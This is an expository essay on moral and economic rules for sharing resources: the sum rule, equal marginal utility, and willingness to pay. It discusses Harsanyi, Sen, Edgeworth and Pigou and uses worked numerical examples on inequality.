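# Total utility, equal marginal utility and total wealth: how three rules for sharing treat inequality

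## The three rules and the terms they use

Governments that set taxes, hospitals that ration a drug and parents who divide an estate all have to decide who gets how much. A rule for sharing ranks possible outcomes from better to worse. The best-known is the sum rule, which picks the option with the largest total well-being. It comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges an outcome by the total well-being in it. The equal-marginal-utility rule is closely related. It divides a resource so that the next unit would do the same amount of good whoever received it. The wealth rule, which comes from the economic analysis of law, adds up money rather than well-being. It picks the option for which people would pay the most in total.

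None of the three formulas contains a term for inequality, but the rules treat inequality quite differently. The sum rule often confuses people because it gives no weight to an even spread of well-being, yet frequently favours an even spread of money.

### Utility, and what it takes to add it up

In the sum rule, utility means how well a person's life goes, expressed as a quantity. Economists also use the word in another sense, and the philosopher Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks this has done real damage. In much of economic theory, a utility function is any set of numbers that represents someone's preferences. By definition, tea then has more utility for a person than coffee if and only if she prefers tea, and nothing follows about how good tea is for her.

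The problem gets worse when the numbers come from choices between gambles. Economists can describe a person with suitably consistent preferences as maximising her expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. She is then neutral about risk to "utility" by definition, but it doesn't follow that one unit of well-being for certain is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two units or none. Broome thinks philosophers should stop using "utility" to mean well-being, though he says many of them have recently started to.

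Only numbers that measure well-being will do for the sum rule, and they have to be numbers of a fairly demanding kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) spells out the assumption: the numbers must allow comparisons of levels of well-being, and of the sizes of gains and losses, between different people as well as within one life. The reason is easy to see. If someone recorded one person's well-being in units a tenth the size of everyone else's, that person's gains would look ten times as large and would swamp the total. (The zero point matters less. With a fixed set of people, adding a constant to one person's score raises the total of every option equally, so the ranking stays as it was.)

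One can make the sum rule correct by definition by choosing each person's units so that equal gains in "utility" mean gains of equal moral importance. The economist Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, grants that few people would resist the rule on those terms, but "mainly because it says so little". Utilitarians have traditionally taken utility to be a fact about people's lives. On that reading, the claim that its sum should be as large as possible has content, and somebody can sensibly deny it.

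A welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one number, by which it ranks the options. Broome writes it as W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), where u₁ is the first person's utility and n is the number of people. The sum rule uses the simplest such function:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Other ways of combining people's utilities give different rules. For example, multiplying the utilities gives the Nash rule, and taking only the lowest gives maximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person.

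### Why the sum rule is indifferent to the spread

Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, model systems that decide who receives aid. They score each person's welfare between 0 and 1 and set the goal of maximizing the sum of the scores. They acknowledge as a limitation that this goal treats a world where half the population is at 1 and the other half at 0 as exactly as good as a world where everybody is at 0.5. For a thousand people, the total is 500 in both worlds.

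The total also doesn't depend on who receives aid, as long as each recipient has room for the full gain. Aid in this model raises a person's welfare by a fixed amount, unless she reaches the ceiling of 1 first. If the amount is 0.2, aid to someone at 0.1 adds 0.2 to the total, and so does aid to someone at 0.7. One of the methods that Jacobsen and Kohli study helps people in order from the lowest score upwards. Maximizing the total doesn't require this order, which only looks like special concern for the badly off. Giving the same number of grants to people at 0.7 instead of people at 0.1 would raise the total just as much. Starting from the bottom is still a safe way to maximize the total, because it leaves until last the people above 0.8, who would reach the ceiling before getting the full gain.

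In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim describe a simple case in which Andre is worse off than Beatrice and someone can give either of them the same increase in well-being. Utilitarianism ranks the two options equally.

When totals differ even slightly, the sum rule ranks the larger one higher, however unequally it is distributed. If one of the 500 people at the bottom of the earlier unequal world of a thousand people rises from 0 to 0.01, the total becomes 500.01, and the rule ranks this world above the one where everybody has 0.5. Sen objects more generally that even the smallest gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality.

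### The transfer principle, weak and strong

Economists use the Pigou-Dalton transfer as an exact test of whether a ranking is sensitive to inequality. The transfer moves some amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one without loss, narrows the gap between them, and leaves everyone else where they were. *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* (Adler 2013) traces the test to Arthur Pigou's 1912 book *Wealth and Welfare* and a 1920 article by Hugh Dalton.

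The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with four people whose levels of well-being are 10, 2, 25 and 5. Moving 3 units from the person at 10 to the person at 2 produces 7, 5, 25 and 5. The total was 42 and is still 42. That holds for every such transfer, and the proof takes one line. Let h be the utility of the better-off person, l that of the worse-off person, and d the amount moved. After the transfer their joint utility is

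(h − d) + (l + d) = h + l

and since nobody else's utility has changed, the sum over the whole population hasn't either. One can also get from the half-and-half world to the equal one by such steps alone: pair each person at 1 with a person at 0, and move half a unit within each pair.

Whether the sum rule satisfies the transfer principle depends on how the principle is worded. The strong form requires a ranking to count every Pigou-Dalton transfer of utility as an improvement, while the weak form requires only that no such transfer count as a change for the worse. The sum rule ranks the outcomes before and after the transfer as equally good, so it satisfies the weak form and violates the strong one. Writers who use the strong form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, say that utilitarianism fails the principle, and those who use the weak form say that it passes, but they agree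 on how the sum rule ranks the outcomes.

The weak form still rules out some welfare functions, such as one that adds up the squares of people's utilities. That function gives 104 for the pair at 10 and 2 and 74 for the pair at 7 and 5, so it ranks the transfer as a loss and favours inequality for its own sake. The sum rule passes the weak form because it ranks all distributions with the same total equally.

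Adler and Broome both rule out transfers so large that the two people swap places, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that the gap between them shrink. The two versions are equivalent if the ranking is impartial, meaning that it depends on how many people are at each level and not on who they are. For example, moving 5 units from a person at 10 to a person at 2 leaves them at 5 and 7. An impartial ranking ranks this equally with 7 and 5, the result of moving 3 units.

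### Unequal money and unequal well-being

The transfers discussed so far are transfers of utility. Adler points out that the transfer principle can apply to any good, and that economists who measure inequality usually apply it to income, whereas he applies it to well-being. People who say that utilitarians don't care about inequality tend not to distinguish between inequality of income and inequality of well-being.

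Suppose a transfer moves 100 dollars from a rich man to a poor woman. The total amount of money stays the same, but total utility probably rises, since she is likely to gain more utility from the 100 dollars than he loses. If he loses 1 unit of utility and she gains 5, the total rises by 4, so the sum rule ranks the transfer as an improvement. The narrower gap between the two people doesn't affect this ranking. In a Pigou-Dalton transfer of utility, the gain equals the loss by definition. If he loses 3 units and she gains 3, the total is unchanged and the sum rule ranks the two outcomes equally.

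Equality of money doesn't guarantee equality of well-being. If two people earn the same salary but one is healthy and the other is in constant pain, their well-being is unequal. Bringing them closer to the same level of well-being might well require unequal incomes.

Marginal utility is the extra utility that a person gets from one more unit of a resource. Most arguments about sharing assume that it diminishes, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Sen points out that marginal utility is a counterfactual notion, since it concerns what would happen if someone had one more unit than she actually has. If utilities are observable at all, an observer could check whether two people have equal utility, but checking whether they have equal marginal utility would also require a view about circumstances that never arose.

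The equal-marginal-utility rule calls for the division at which these extra gains are the same for everyone. With MU₁ for the first person's marginal utility at her share, and so on, it reads:

MU₁ = MU₂ = … = MUₙ

This rule usually picks the same division as the sum rule, although it looks more egalitarian. Sen derives it from the sum rule, using the example of a cake divided among people whose marginal utility diminishes. Moving a crumb from one person to another raises total utility whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses. The total is therefore largest only when no such move remains, and with a finely divisible cake that ordinarily happens where marginal utilities are equal. The people's total utilities may still differ greatly.

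The two rules can lead to different divisions, however. If the goods come in lumps, such as kidneys or houses, exact equality at the margin may be impossible. Sen's version for such cases is that no further transfer should bring the gainers more utility than the losers lose. Increasing marginal utility is a more serious problem. If two people share 120 units and each has a utility equal to the square of her share, the equal-marginal-utility rule selects 60 units each, because their marginal utilities are equal there. Their total utility is then 3,600 + 3,600 = 7,200, the smallest of any division of the 120 units, while giving everything to one of them yields 14,400.

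### Willingness to pay, and the wealth rule

Willingness to pay is the most money that a person would give up to get something. It depends on how much she wants the thing and also on how much money she has. The wealth rule adds up these amounts. Where v₁ is the most that the first person would pay for what an option gives her, the rule is to choose the option with the largest

V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

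Because willingness to pay depends on means, V does not always rise and fall with total utility. Suppose a wealthy patient would pay 2,000 dollars for a course of medicine that relieves a mild complaint, and a poor patient with a grave illness could pay only 300. The wealth rule favours the wealthy patient, even if the poor one would gain far more well-being. When the thing to divide is money itself, the rule does not determine who should have it.

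### Two people and 120 units

A very small case is enough to pull the rules apart. Two people, A and B, share 120 units of some resource. A receives a units and B receives b units, with a + b = 120. Their utilities are:

A's utility = √a

B's utility = 2√b

Marginal utility diminishes for both A and B. A's first unit raises A's utility from 0 to 1, but raising it from 5 to 6 takes eleven units, from 25 to 36. B gets twice as much utility as A from a share of the same size, so B gets 10 from 25 units and 12 from 36. Sen discusses a pair with the same two-to-one ratio, in which a disabled person gets half as much utility as the other person from any given income. Under the sum rule, the best division is the one that maximizes √a + 2√b. Rules that count inequality apply a different formula to the same two utilities.

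If the units are money, the wealth rule ranks all divisions equally. A dollar is worth a dollar to whoever holds it, so V = a + b = 120 for every division, and giving A everything ties with giving A and B 60 each. If the units were doses of a drug, applying the wealth rule would also require knowing how much A and B could pay, which can't be worked out from the two square roots.

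## The case for maximising total utility

Defenders of the sum rule accept that it treats an equal world and an unequal one as equally good when their totals match. Their case starts from impartiality. Mill credited Bentham with the dictum that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that from the point of view of the universe one person's good matters no more than anyone else's.

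But impartiality alone doesn't require adding up utilities. Maximin is also impartial, since it depends on how low the lowest level is and not on who is at it. Bentham told his readers to add up the good that an act does to each person affected, do the same for the bad, and "take the balance". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, observes that Bentham never tried to justify adding in particular. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think that Mill, Sidgwick and the twentieth-century philosopher Richard Hare took adding for granted, and that the economist John Harsanyi finally supplied the missing argument.

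### Equal weight for equal interests

Hare gives a short argument for maximising total utility in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982). On Hare's view, someone who makes a moral judgement prescribes for every situation of the same kind, whichever position she would occupy in it. She must therefore imagine being in the position of everyone affected, with their desires in place of her own, as if she were going to occupy all of those positions in random order. Her own interests count only as those of one affected party among others. Equal interests then get equal weight, so a benefit to one person is worth as much as an equal benefit to another. Hare concludes that she serves everyone's interests best, when they are weighted this way, by maximising the total benefit.

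The crucial step is from giving people equal weight to giving their equal gains equal value. Suppose someone can give 3 units of well-being either to a person at 2 or to a person at 10. Hare thinks that impartiality makes the two gifts equally good. But someone who prefers to help the person at 2 can also claim to be impartial, since she would still favour whoever was at 2 if the two swapped places. Hare's view is supported by the fact that someone who was going to live both lives would gain 3 units in total from either gift.

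Hare grants that a utilitarian is indifferent between equal and unequal distributions with the same total utility. He doesn't think this puts utility at odds with justice, because he sees no way to be just between competing interests except to give equal interests equal weight. He also expects maximising total utility to favour fairly equal shares of actual goods, partly because marginal utility diminishes and partly because inequality causes envy and hatred.

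Critics often object that the rule counts a sadist's pleasure in torture towards the total. Hare replies that the victim will normally suffer more than the sadist enjoys, that sadists can often find substitute pleasures, and that indulging them has enormous side-effects. One can invent a case where torture would still maximise total utility, but Hare doesn't accept people's intuitions about it as evidence. He distinguishes the everyday principles that people learn and apply under stress from the unhurried, fully informed reasoning that selects those principles. He places intuitions at the everyday level, where they developed to deal with cases that people actually meet.

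This answers the objection about the sadist fairly well, but it is less help with objections about how well-being is distributed, because hard cases of that kind are common. A hospital may well have to choose between a treatment that does slightly more good in total and one that does slightly less but helps much sicker patients.

### An equal chance of being anyone

By the time Harsanyi took up the question, many economists had abandoned the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities. According to the abstract of his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the idea had not withstood criticism from followers of the economist Pareto. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with any function that suited one's ethical or political values. Harsanyi gave two arguments that leave far less choice of function.

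His impartial observer argument, which he first published in 1953, begins with a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it. Nobody would call that a moral judgement. It would become one, in Harsanyi's view, if the millionaire chose between capitalism and socialism as though he had the same chance of ending up in any position in either society, with the tastes of whoever held that position. If there are n positions, each has a probability of 1/n. The choice is now an ordinary choice under risk, and according to standard decision theory a rational person facing risk maximises expected utility. Here that is

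(1/n)(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)

or in other words the average utility in the society. With a fixed number of people, the average and the total always rank options the same way, so the observer follows the sum rule.

For example, suppose that three people have utilities of 10, 10 and 10 in one society and 20, 10 and 3 in another. The observer's expected utility is 10 in the first and 11 in the second, so she picks the second. A cautious reader may feel that she ought to worry more about landing at 3. Harsanyi's answer is that the worry is already in the numbers. If she dreads poverty so much that she would give up a lot to avoid a small chance of it, then the poor position has a very low utility, and marking it down again for the risk would count the same fear twice. (The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device and had the people behind his veil of ignorance secure the worst position instead,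 which Harsanyi thought irrational.)

Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, list several weak points in this argument. The equal probabilities rest on an old and disputed principle of Laplace's, that someone with no information about which possibility is true should treat them all as equally likely. If the observer forms her own probabilities instead, the people in the society get unequal weights, and another observer may arrive at different weights. One could insist on equal chances as a matter of ethics, but Mongin and Pivato think this would defeat the argument's purpose, which was to rely as much as possible on ignorance rather than moral assumptions.

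They also doubt that the observer can do what the argument requires. She may be able to imagine some of what Cleopatra or Shakespeare cared about, but presumably not all of it. And if she sets aside all her own preferences, it is unclear who is judging.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument, from 1955, needs no imagined change of places. Its objects are lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it has three premises:

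- Each individual's preferences between lotteries obey expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences between lotteries obey it too. (These can be the moral preferences of a single person who is judging on everyone's behalf.)
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent as well.

A person obeys expected utility theory, roughly, if their preferences meet three conditions. They rank all lotteries consistently. They consider no outcome so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. And their ranking of two lotteries stays the same if the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet these conditions, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers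 are called von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and only their zero point and unit are arbitrary.

From the three premises Harsanyi derived that social utility has the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where the a's and b are constants. A slightly stronger version of the third premise makes all the weights positive. It adds that society prefers one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

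The proof starts from the assumption that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. The social value of a lottery can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a coin toss decides which of two lotteries is played, each person's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities from the two lotteries. Social utility is also halfway between its two values, because society obeys expected utility theory too. The function that turns individual utilities into social utility must therefore take midpoints to midpoints, and the same reasoning applies to any other proportions. Only a straight-line function does this, which for several numbers means a weighted sum plus a constant.

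A two-person example shows what this implies for inequality. Option Left gives Ann 10 units of utility and Ben 0, option Right gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and option Level gives each of them 5. Suppose society favours neither person, so that Left and Right are equally good. Then, by expected utility theory, a coin toss between Left and Right is exactly as good as Left. The toss gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 5 each, the same as Level. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and Level, so society must be too, which makes Level exactly as good as Left. This indifference to inequality follows from assumptions about risk and unanimity, without any premise about inequality itself.

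### Why defenders accept the indifference

A defender of the sum rule can argue more directly for this result. The rule counts gains in well-being, not dollars, so if money does more for a poor woman than for a rich man, the rule already accounts for that. A unit of well-being is by definition worth the same to whoever has it. Someone who cares how well people's lives go, and has no favourites, seems to have no reason left to prefer one recipient to another.

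Giving extra weight to the worse-off person also has a drawback. If Ann is badly off and Ben is not, it will sometimes mean choosing a gain of 3 units for Ann over a gain of 4 for Ben. Ben could object that he loses more than she gains.

The definition guarantees that a unit of utility does Ann as much good as it does Ben, but not that equal amounts of good matter equally morally. On the priority view they don't, because gains carry more weight the worse off their recipient is. Sen and Williams object that when utilities are summed, persons count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petrol consumption. A defender of maximising total utility can respond to both objections by asking which premises of Harsanyi's theorem the objectors reject.

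### Where equal weights come from

The theorem so far allows Ann's weight to be a hundred times Ben's. Harsanyi made the weights equal by adding a symmetry axiom, which requires society to treat everyone's utility the same way.

However, the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, illustrate the problem with two people. Halving all of Ben's utility numbers doesn't change his preferences, but society must then double his weight to keep its ranking the same. Equal weights are meaningful only if there is a common unit, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method doesn't provide one because it treats each person separately. Greaves, who otherwise defends Harsanyi, accepts this criticism. On its own, the theorem supports at most a weighted sum, so a defender of the plain sum needs another basis for comparing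 people's utilities. Harsanyi believed that people make such comparisons every day by imagining themselves in one another's position.

The economist Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, reaches equal weights by a different route. He begins by arguing that only utility matters. He thinks nothing would matter morally in a world without conscious beings, or in one whose inhabitants could perceive things but couldn't be happy or miserable. From this he infers that where there are beings with feelings, things matter only through their effects on those feelings. A critic could accept both claims about these worlds and still reject the inference. Fairness, for instance, might matter only where there are beings who can be happy or miserable, but for some reason other than its effect on their happiness.

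To justify adding up utilities, Ng relies on his earlier theorem. Its main axiom is that society prefers one option to another if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. He combines this with the observation that people cannot notice arbitrarily small differences. The argument is roughly this. Suppose a change gives Ann the smallest improvement she can notice and makes Ben worse off by slightly less than the smallest loss he can notice. Ann is in favour and Ben is indifferent, so by the axiom society should make the change. The same is true with the roles reversed. A barely noticeable step for Ann therefore can't count for appreciably more or less than one for Ben, and if the steps count equally, society should add them up. In a later essay, *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses this just perceivable increment of happiness, an idea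 from the economist Edgeworth, to defend comparisons between people more generally.

The axiom applies even when Ben is in misery and Ann is already doing very well. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would reject it in that case, although it sounds harmless because nobody objects to the change. The axiom also makes the noticeable step the unit of well-being, so someone who notices finer differences has more units at stake in the same experience.

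Ng also thinks that society should add up happiness alone, because people's preferences can differ from what makes them happy. A man who volunteers for a fatal mission to save his country prefers an outcome that is bad for him. If society counts both his countrymen's happiness and his preference for it, it counts their happiness twice. Harsanyi adds up preferences, after correcting them for false beliefs, careless reasoning and strong passing emotions.

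### Are the numbers amounts of well-being?

The best-known objection to Harsanyi comes from Sen, and John Weymark later put it in formal terms. Even if the theorem is correct, it concerns von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and these represent a person's choices under risk. Nothing in the premises makes them measure how well her life goes. (This is the ambiguity in the word "utility" that Broome complains about.)

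Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the objection by supposing that each person's well-being is the cube of her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. If two people have utilities of 2 and 2 under one option and 1 and 3 under the other, both sums are 4, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the options equally. The first option gives well-being of 8 and 8, for a total of 16, while the second gives 1 and 27, for a total of 28, so the second is better under the sum rule. Harsanyi's formula would be adding up cube roots of well-being, which puts extra weight on gains to people who have little, so in this example his theorem would have led him to a version of the priority view.

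Some people dismissed these utilities as mere attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied that the risks people take are evidence of how strongly they want things. A man who pays 5 dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 1,000 dollars must care at least a thousand times as much about winning the prize as about losing the 5 dollars, although the prize is only 200 times the stake. Perhaps he badly needs a car and the prize would cover the deposit. Harsanyi also gives the example of someone who risks his life to escape a government that has barred him from university. Harsanyi sees nothing wrong with giving high priority to such a desire.

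This makes it plausible that risk-taking is some evidence of how strong a person's desires are. It doesn't show that the two are proportional, and the cube example depends on whether they are. A person may be more willing than her neighbour to gamble for the car without wanting it more.

In his direct exchange with Sen, Harsanyi instead argued that if individuals and society both follow the axioms, society in practice maximises a weighted sum of these utilities. He called refusing to describe them as welfare a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen held that he could judge the size of welfare gains by introspection, without consulting anyone's choices between lotteries.

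Greaves describes Sen's side as the dominant one in the literature, and argues against it. She concedes that Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point, but thinks it had less substance than Sen supposed. Before decision theory, when utilitarians said that one gain in happiness was twice as large as another, their words did not pick out a single scale. The von Neumann-Morgenstern scale is one acceptable way of making the claim precise, and on that scale Harsanyi's conclusion really is utilitarian. If she is right, the cube example describes a different choice of scale, not a discovery that somebody could make about well-being. But then the priority view and the sum rule may sometimes be two descriptions of the same ranking, and a defender of the sum rule can't claim to have refuted the priority view by adopting a scale.

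Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They accept Sen's argument that the utilities might fail to measure well-being, but say the fiercest critics mistake it for a proof that they do fail. Further axioms could link utility to well-being, and each set would need judging on its merits. Without such axioms, society still ranks options by adding up one term for each person, but each term may be a curved function of that person's well-being. The priority view has the same form. Adding up separate terms is enough to make trade-offs among some people independent of how well off everyone else is.

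### Fair chances

In 1967 Peter Diamond attacked the premise that society's preferences obey expected utility theory. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the only dose of a drug, and it would do them equal good. Giving it to Ann is then as good as giving it to Ben, so under expected utility theory tossing a coin for it can be no better than handing it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

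Harsanyi replied that when people decide what is in the common interest, they should follow standards of rationality at least as high as those they apply to their own affairs. Another argument for his view concerns what happens after the toss. If the coin has picked Ann, she is about to get the drug and Ben is not, just as if someone had chosen her outright. A person who thinks a toss is always better than handing over the drug would have to toss again.

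Diamond's supporters will say it matters that Ben has already had his chance. If it does, then "Ann gets the drug after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the drug because somebody picked her" are different outcomes, and expected utility theory allows society to rank one above the other. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, includes the fairness of the procedure in the description of a social state, and shows that a welfare function of Harsanyi's type then escapes Diamond's criticism. The function reflects whatever ideas of procedural fairness the members of the society hold. However, the premise then excludes less than it seemed to, because describing the outcomes more finely can turn many apparent violations into consistent preferences.

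A coin toss does not answer someone who objects to unequal results, because one person ends up without the drug either way. Such a critic rejects Harsanyi's premise about unanimity. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben were each indifferent between the toss and Level, but only Level is sure to leave them equal. Greaves acknowledges that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to deny that society must share Ann and Ben's indifference.

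### When people disagree about the odds

All of this assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. The theorem fails without this assumption, and Mongin and Pivato regard that failure as a deeper problem than Sen's objection because it affects every use of the result. For example, consider a project that would make Ann gain 10 units and Ben lose 15 if the summer is dry, but make Ben gain 10 and Ann lose 15 if it is wet. Ann is 90 per cent sure of a dry summer and Ben is 90 per cent sure of a wet one, so each expects to gain 7.5 units. Both therefore favour the project, even though it would reduce total utility by 5 units whatever the weather.

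Society can't both respect their agreement and maximise the expected total. In a 1995 paper, Mongin proved that the conflict is general. If two people have different utilities and agree on at least one ranking, the premises are consistent only if both people also assign the same probabilities. A defender of the sum rule can give up the unanimity premise for cases like this one, where people agree only because at least one is mistaken about the odds. The theorem still holds wherever people assign the same probabilities.

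## Equal marginal utility, and when the sum favours equality

Harsanyi's theorem is about the spread of utility, but most disputes over sharing are about goods such as money, medicine, land or somebody's time. The sum rule rarely ranks two divisions of these goods equally. The best division under this rule depends on how much utility each person would get from one more unit, and under some fairly ordinary assumptions, everyone should get an equal share.

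### Why the total peaks where marginal utilities are equal

In the example of the 120 units, A's utility is √a and B's is 2√b. Suppose A and B start with 60 units each. Losing one unit would lower A's utility by about 0.065, and gaining it would raise B's by about 0.129, so moving the unit raises the total by about 0.064. Moving a second unit raises the total by slightly less, because A's marginal utility rises as A's share shrinks and B's falls as B's share grows. Eventually the two marginal utilities are equal, and any further transfer would lower A's utility by more than it raised B's.

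Calculus gives the exact point. A's marginal utility is the slope of √a, which is 1/(2√a), and B's is the slope of 2√b, which is 1/√b. These are equal when √b = 2√a, or in other words when b = 4a. Since the shares must add up to 120,

a = 24 and b = 96

A's utility is then √24, or about 4.9, and B's is 2√96, or about 19.6. The total is 24.5, compared with 23.2 for equal shares. B had twice A's utility when they had 60 units each, and now has four times as much. (For Sen, results of this kind are a serious moral objection to the sum rule.)

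The same reasoning covers any number of people. Sen's cake example showed that the best division ordinarily has equal marginal utilities. Diminishing marginal utility implies the converse, that a division with equal marginal utilities is the best one. Suppose everyone's marginal utility is 5 per unit. Any rearrangement then takes units worth at least 5 each from the losers and gives the gainers units worth at most 5 each, so the total can't rise.

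This assumes that the amount to share is fixed. If a transfer changes that amount, for example by affecting people's incentives to work, Sen applies the same test after counting the change.

### Bentham, Edgeworth and Pigou

Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, finds the main steps already in Bentham. Bentham held that the richer of two people will be happier, but not by as much as he is richer, and concluded that total happiness grows as fortunes become more equal. Guidi points out that this conclusion depends on assuming that people have equal capacities for happiness. Bentham assumed this largely because he saw no way to find out how people differed.

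Edgeworth dropped that assumption in his 1879 article *The Hedonical Calculus*. On his definition, one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if she gets more pleasure both from any given amount of means and from each addition to it. He first gave everyone just enough to reach the zero point of happiness, then dealt out the rest in small increments. The first increment goes to someone with the highest capacity. The next goes to another person of the same capacity, because the first recipient's marginal utility has dropped. The next most capable group starts to receive increments too, but only when everyone in the first group is so well supplied that an increment does more good further down. Equally capable people end up with equal means, and more capable people end up with more.

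Edgeworth argued that if having nothing means infinite pain, the best division approaches equality as the stock shrinks towards famine, even between people of unequal capacity. This result depends on how bad one assumes having nothing is. In the square-root example, which has no such penalty, B gets four fifths of the stock however small it is.

Edgeworth had worked on the problem before, in a book of 1877. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, sets out the formula that the book used for one person's pleasure:

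pleasure = k(f(y) − f(β))

Here y is the amount of stimulus the person receives, β is the lowest amount that gives any pleasure, k is the person's capacity for pleasure, and f is a curve that rises ever more slowly. If k and β are the same for everyone, equal shares of material means give the largest total. But Edgeworth insisted that equality only follows from the calculation under these conditions, and "is not involved in the very meaning of utility".

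Edgeworth also had firm views about who had the larger k. He thought that capacity rose with a being's place in the order of evolution, and he used supposed differences in capacity to defend the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. He wanted to spend most education money on the classes that were already most advanced. Baccini argues that the framework was built to justify hierarchy from the start, whereas an earlier commentator, Peter Newman, thought that Edgeworth had imposed social Darwinism on a more innocent utilitarian theory. The formula works for any values of k, so the hierarchy came from the values Edgeworth assumed. He offered little evidence for them, claiming only that "we can roughly discriminate capacity for happiness".

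Pigou used the same principle in *The Economics of Welfare* to argue for transfers from rich to poor. A transfer to a poorer man "of similar temperament" satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones, so it must increase total satisfaction, provided that it doesn't shrink the national income. Pigou conceded that the argument would be doubtful if the rich were inherently better at turning income into satisfaction. He gave less weight to the claim that their upbringing makes them better at it. He thought poor people might waste a sudden windfall, but that if the higher income lasted, they or their children would develop the capacity to enjoy it.

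A transfer from a richer to a poorer person with the same utility function raises total utility, but with three or more people it's not always clear what counts as less inequality overall. Pigou concluded that a fall in the standard deviation of incomes, a common measure of spread, probably raises total satisfaction, but not necessarily. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of income. Incomes of 4, 4 and 16 give a total utility of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Incomes of 1, 11 and 12 have the same sum and a smaller standard deviation, but their total utility is only about 7.8 because the poorest person has so much less.

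The principle also yields a rule for taxes. Edgeworth's essay *The Pure Theory of Taxation* (1897, reprinted in 1958) considers the view that the sacrifice taxpayers feel should largely determine how the burden is shared. If the aim is the smallest total sacrifice, each unit of tax should come from whoever would miss it least. For example, if three people have the same diminishing marginal utility and incomes of 100, 60 and 20, a government that needs 50 should take 45 from the richest, 5 from the next and nothing from the poorest, leaving the first two with 55 each. The economist Richard Musgrave, quoted in the blog post *Musgrave's few words on Pigou, Bentham, and Rawls*, describes this rule as a by-product of the general case for distributing income to maximise welfare. He adds that it leaves open why fairness should require the smallest total sacrifice.

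### When the sum rule favours equal shares

Page (1979), in *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, lists the assumptions under which maximising total utility requires completely equal incomes:

- The population and the amount of resources are fixed.
- Each person's utility depends on the resources she gets, and the numbers are comparable between people.
- Everyone's marginal utility is positive and diminishes.
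- Everyone has the same utility function.

Changing the last two assumptions can lead to very different divisions. In the table, A and B share 120 units, where A gets a units and B gets b.

| A's utility | B's utility | Division with the largest total (A, B) | Largest total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √a | √b | 60, 60 | 15.5 | Equal shares and equal utilities |
| √a − 5 | √b | 60, 60 | 10.5 | Equal shares, but A stays 5 behind |
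| a | b | Every division ties | 120 | Indifference to any inequality |
| a² | b² | 120, 0 or 0, 120 | 14,400 | One person gets everything |
| √a | 2√b | 24, 96 | 24.5 | The more efficient user gets more |
| a | 2b | 0, 120 | 240 | The more efficient user gets everything |

Utilitarians are indifferent to how money is distributed, as their critics charge, only if marginal utility is constant and the same for everyone. A dollar then does the same good wherever it goes, so only the number of dollars matters. This is very unlikely to be true of money. Venkatesh (2025), in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, compares what 500 dollars would do for Jeff Bezos, who would probably not notice it, and for a Bangladeshi factory worker, whose yearly income it would roughly double.

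Sen uses "utilitarian equality" to mean the equality of marginal utilities that the sum rule leads to. If everyone has the same diminishing utility function, equalising marginal utilities also equalises total utilities, as in the table's first case. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", since equal well-being is an unintended result of people having the same utility function. If one person is easier to please than another, equal marginal utilities no longer give them equal total utilities. Edgeworth would have agreed with this reasoning, but he drew the opposite moral from it.

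The case where A stays 5 behind has the same cause. If A is in constant pain that money can't relieve, A's utility is 5 lower at every income, but the slope of A's utility curve is unchanged. Income shares under the sum rule depend only on slopes, so A gets no compensation.

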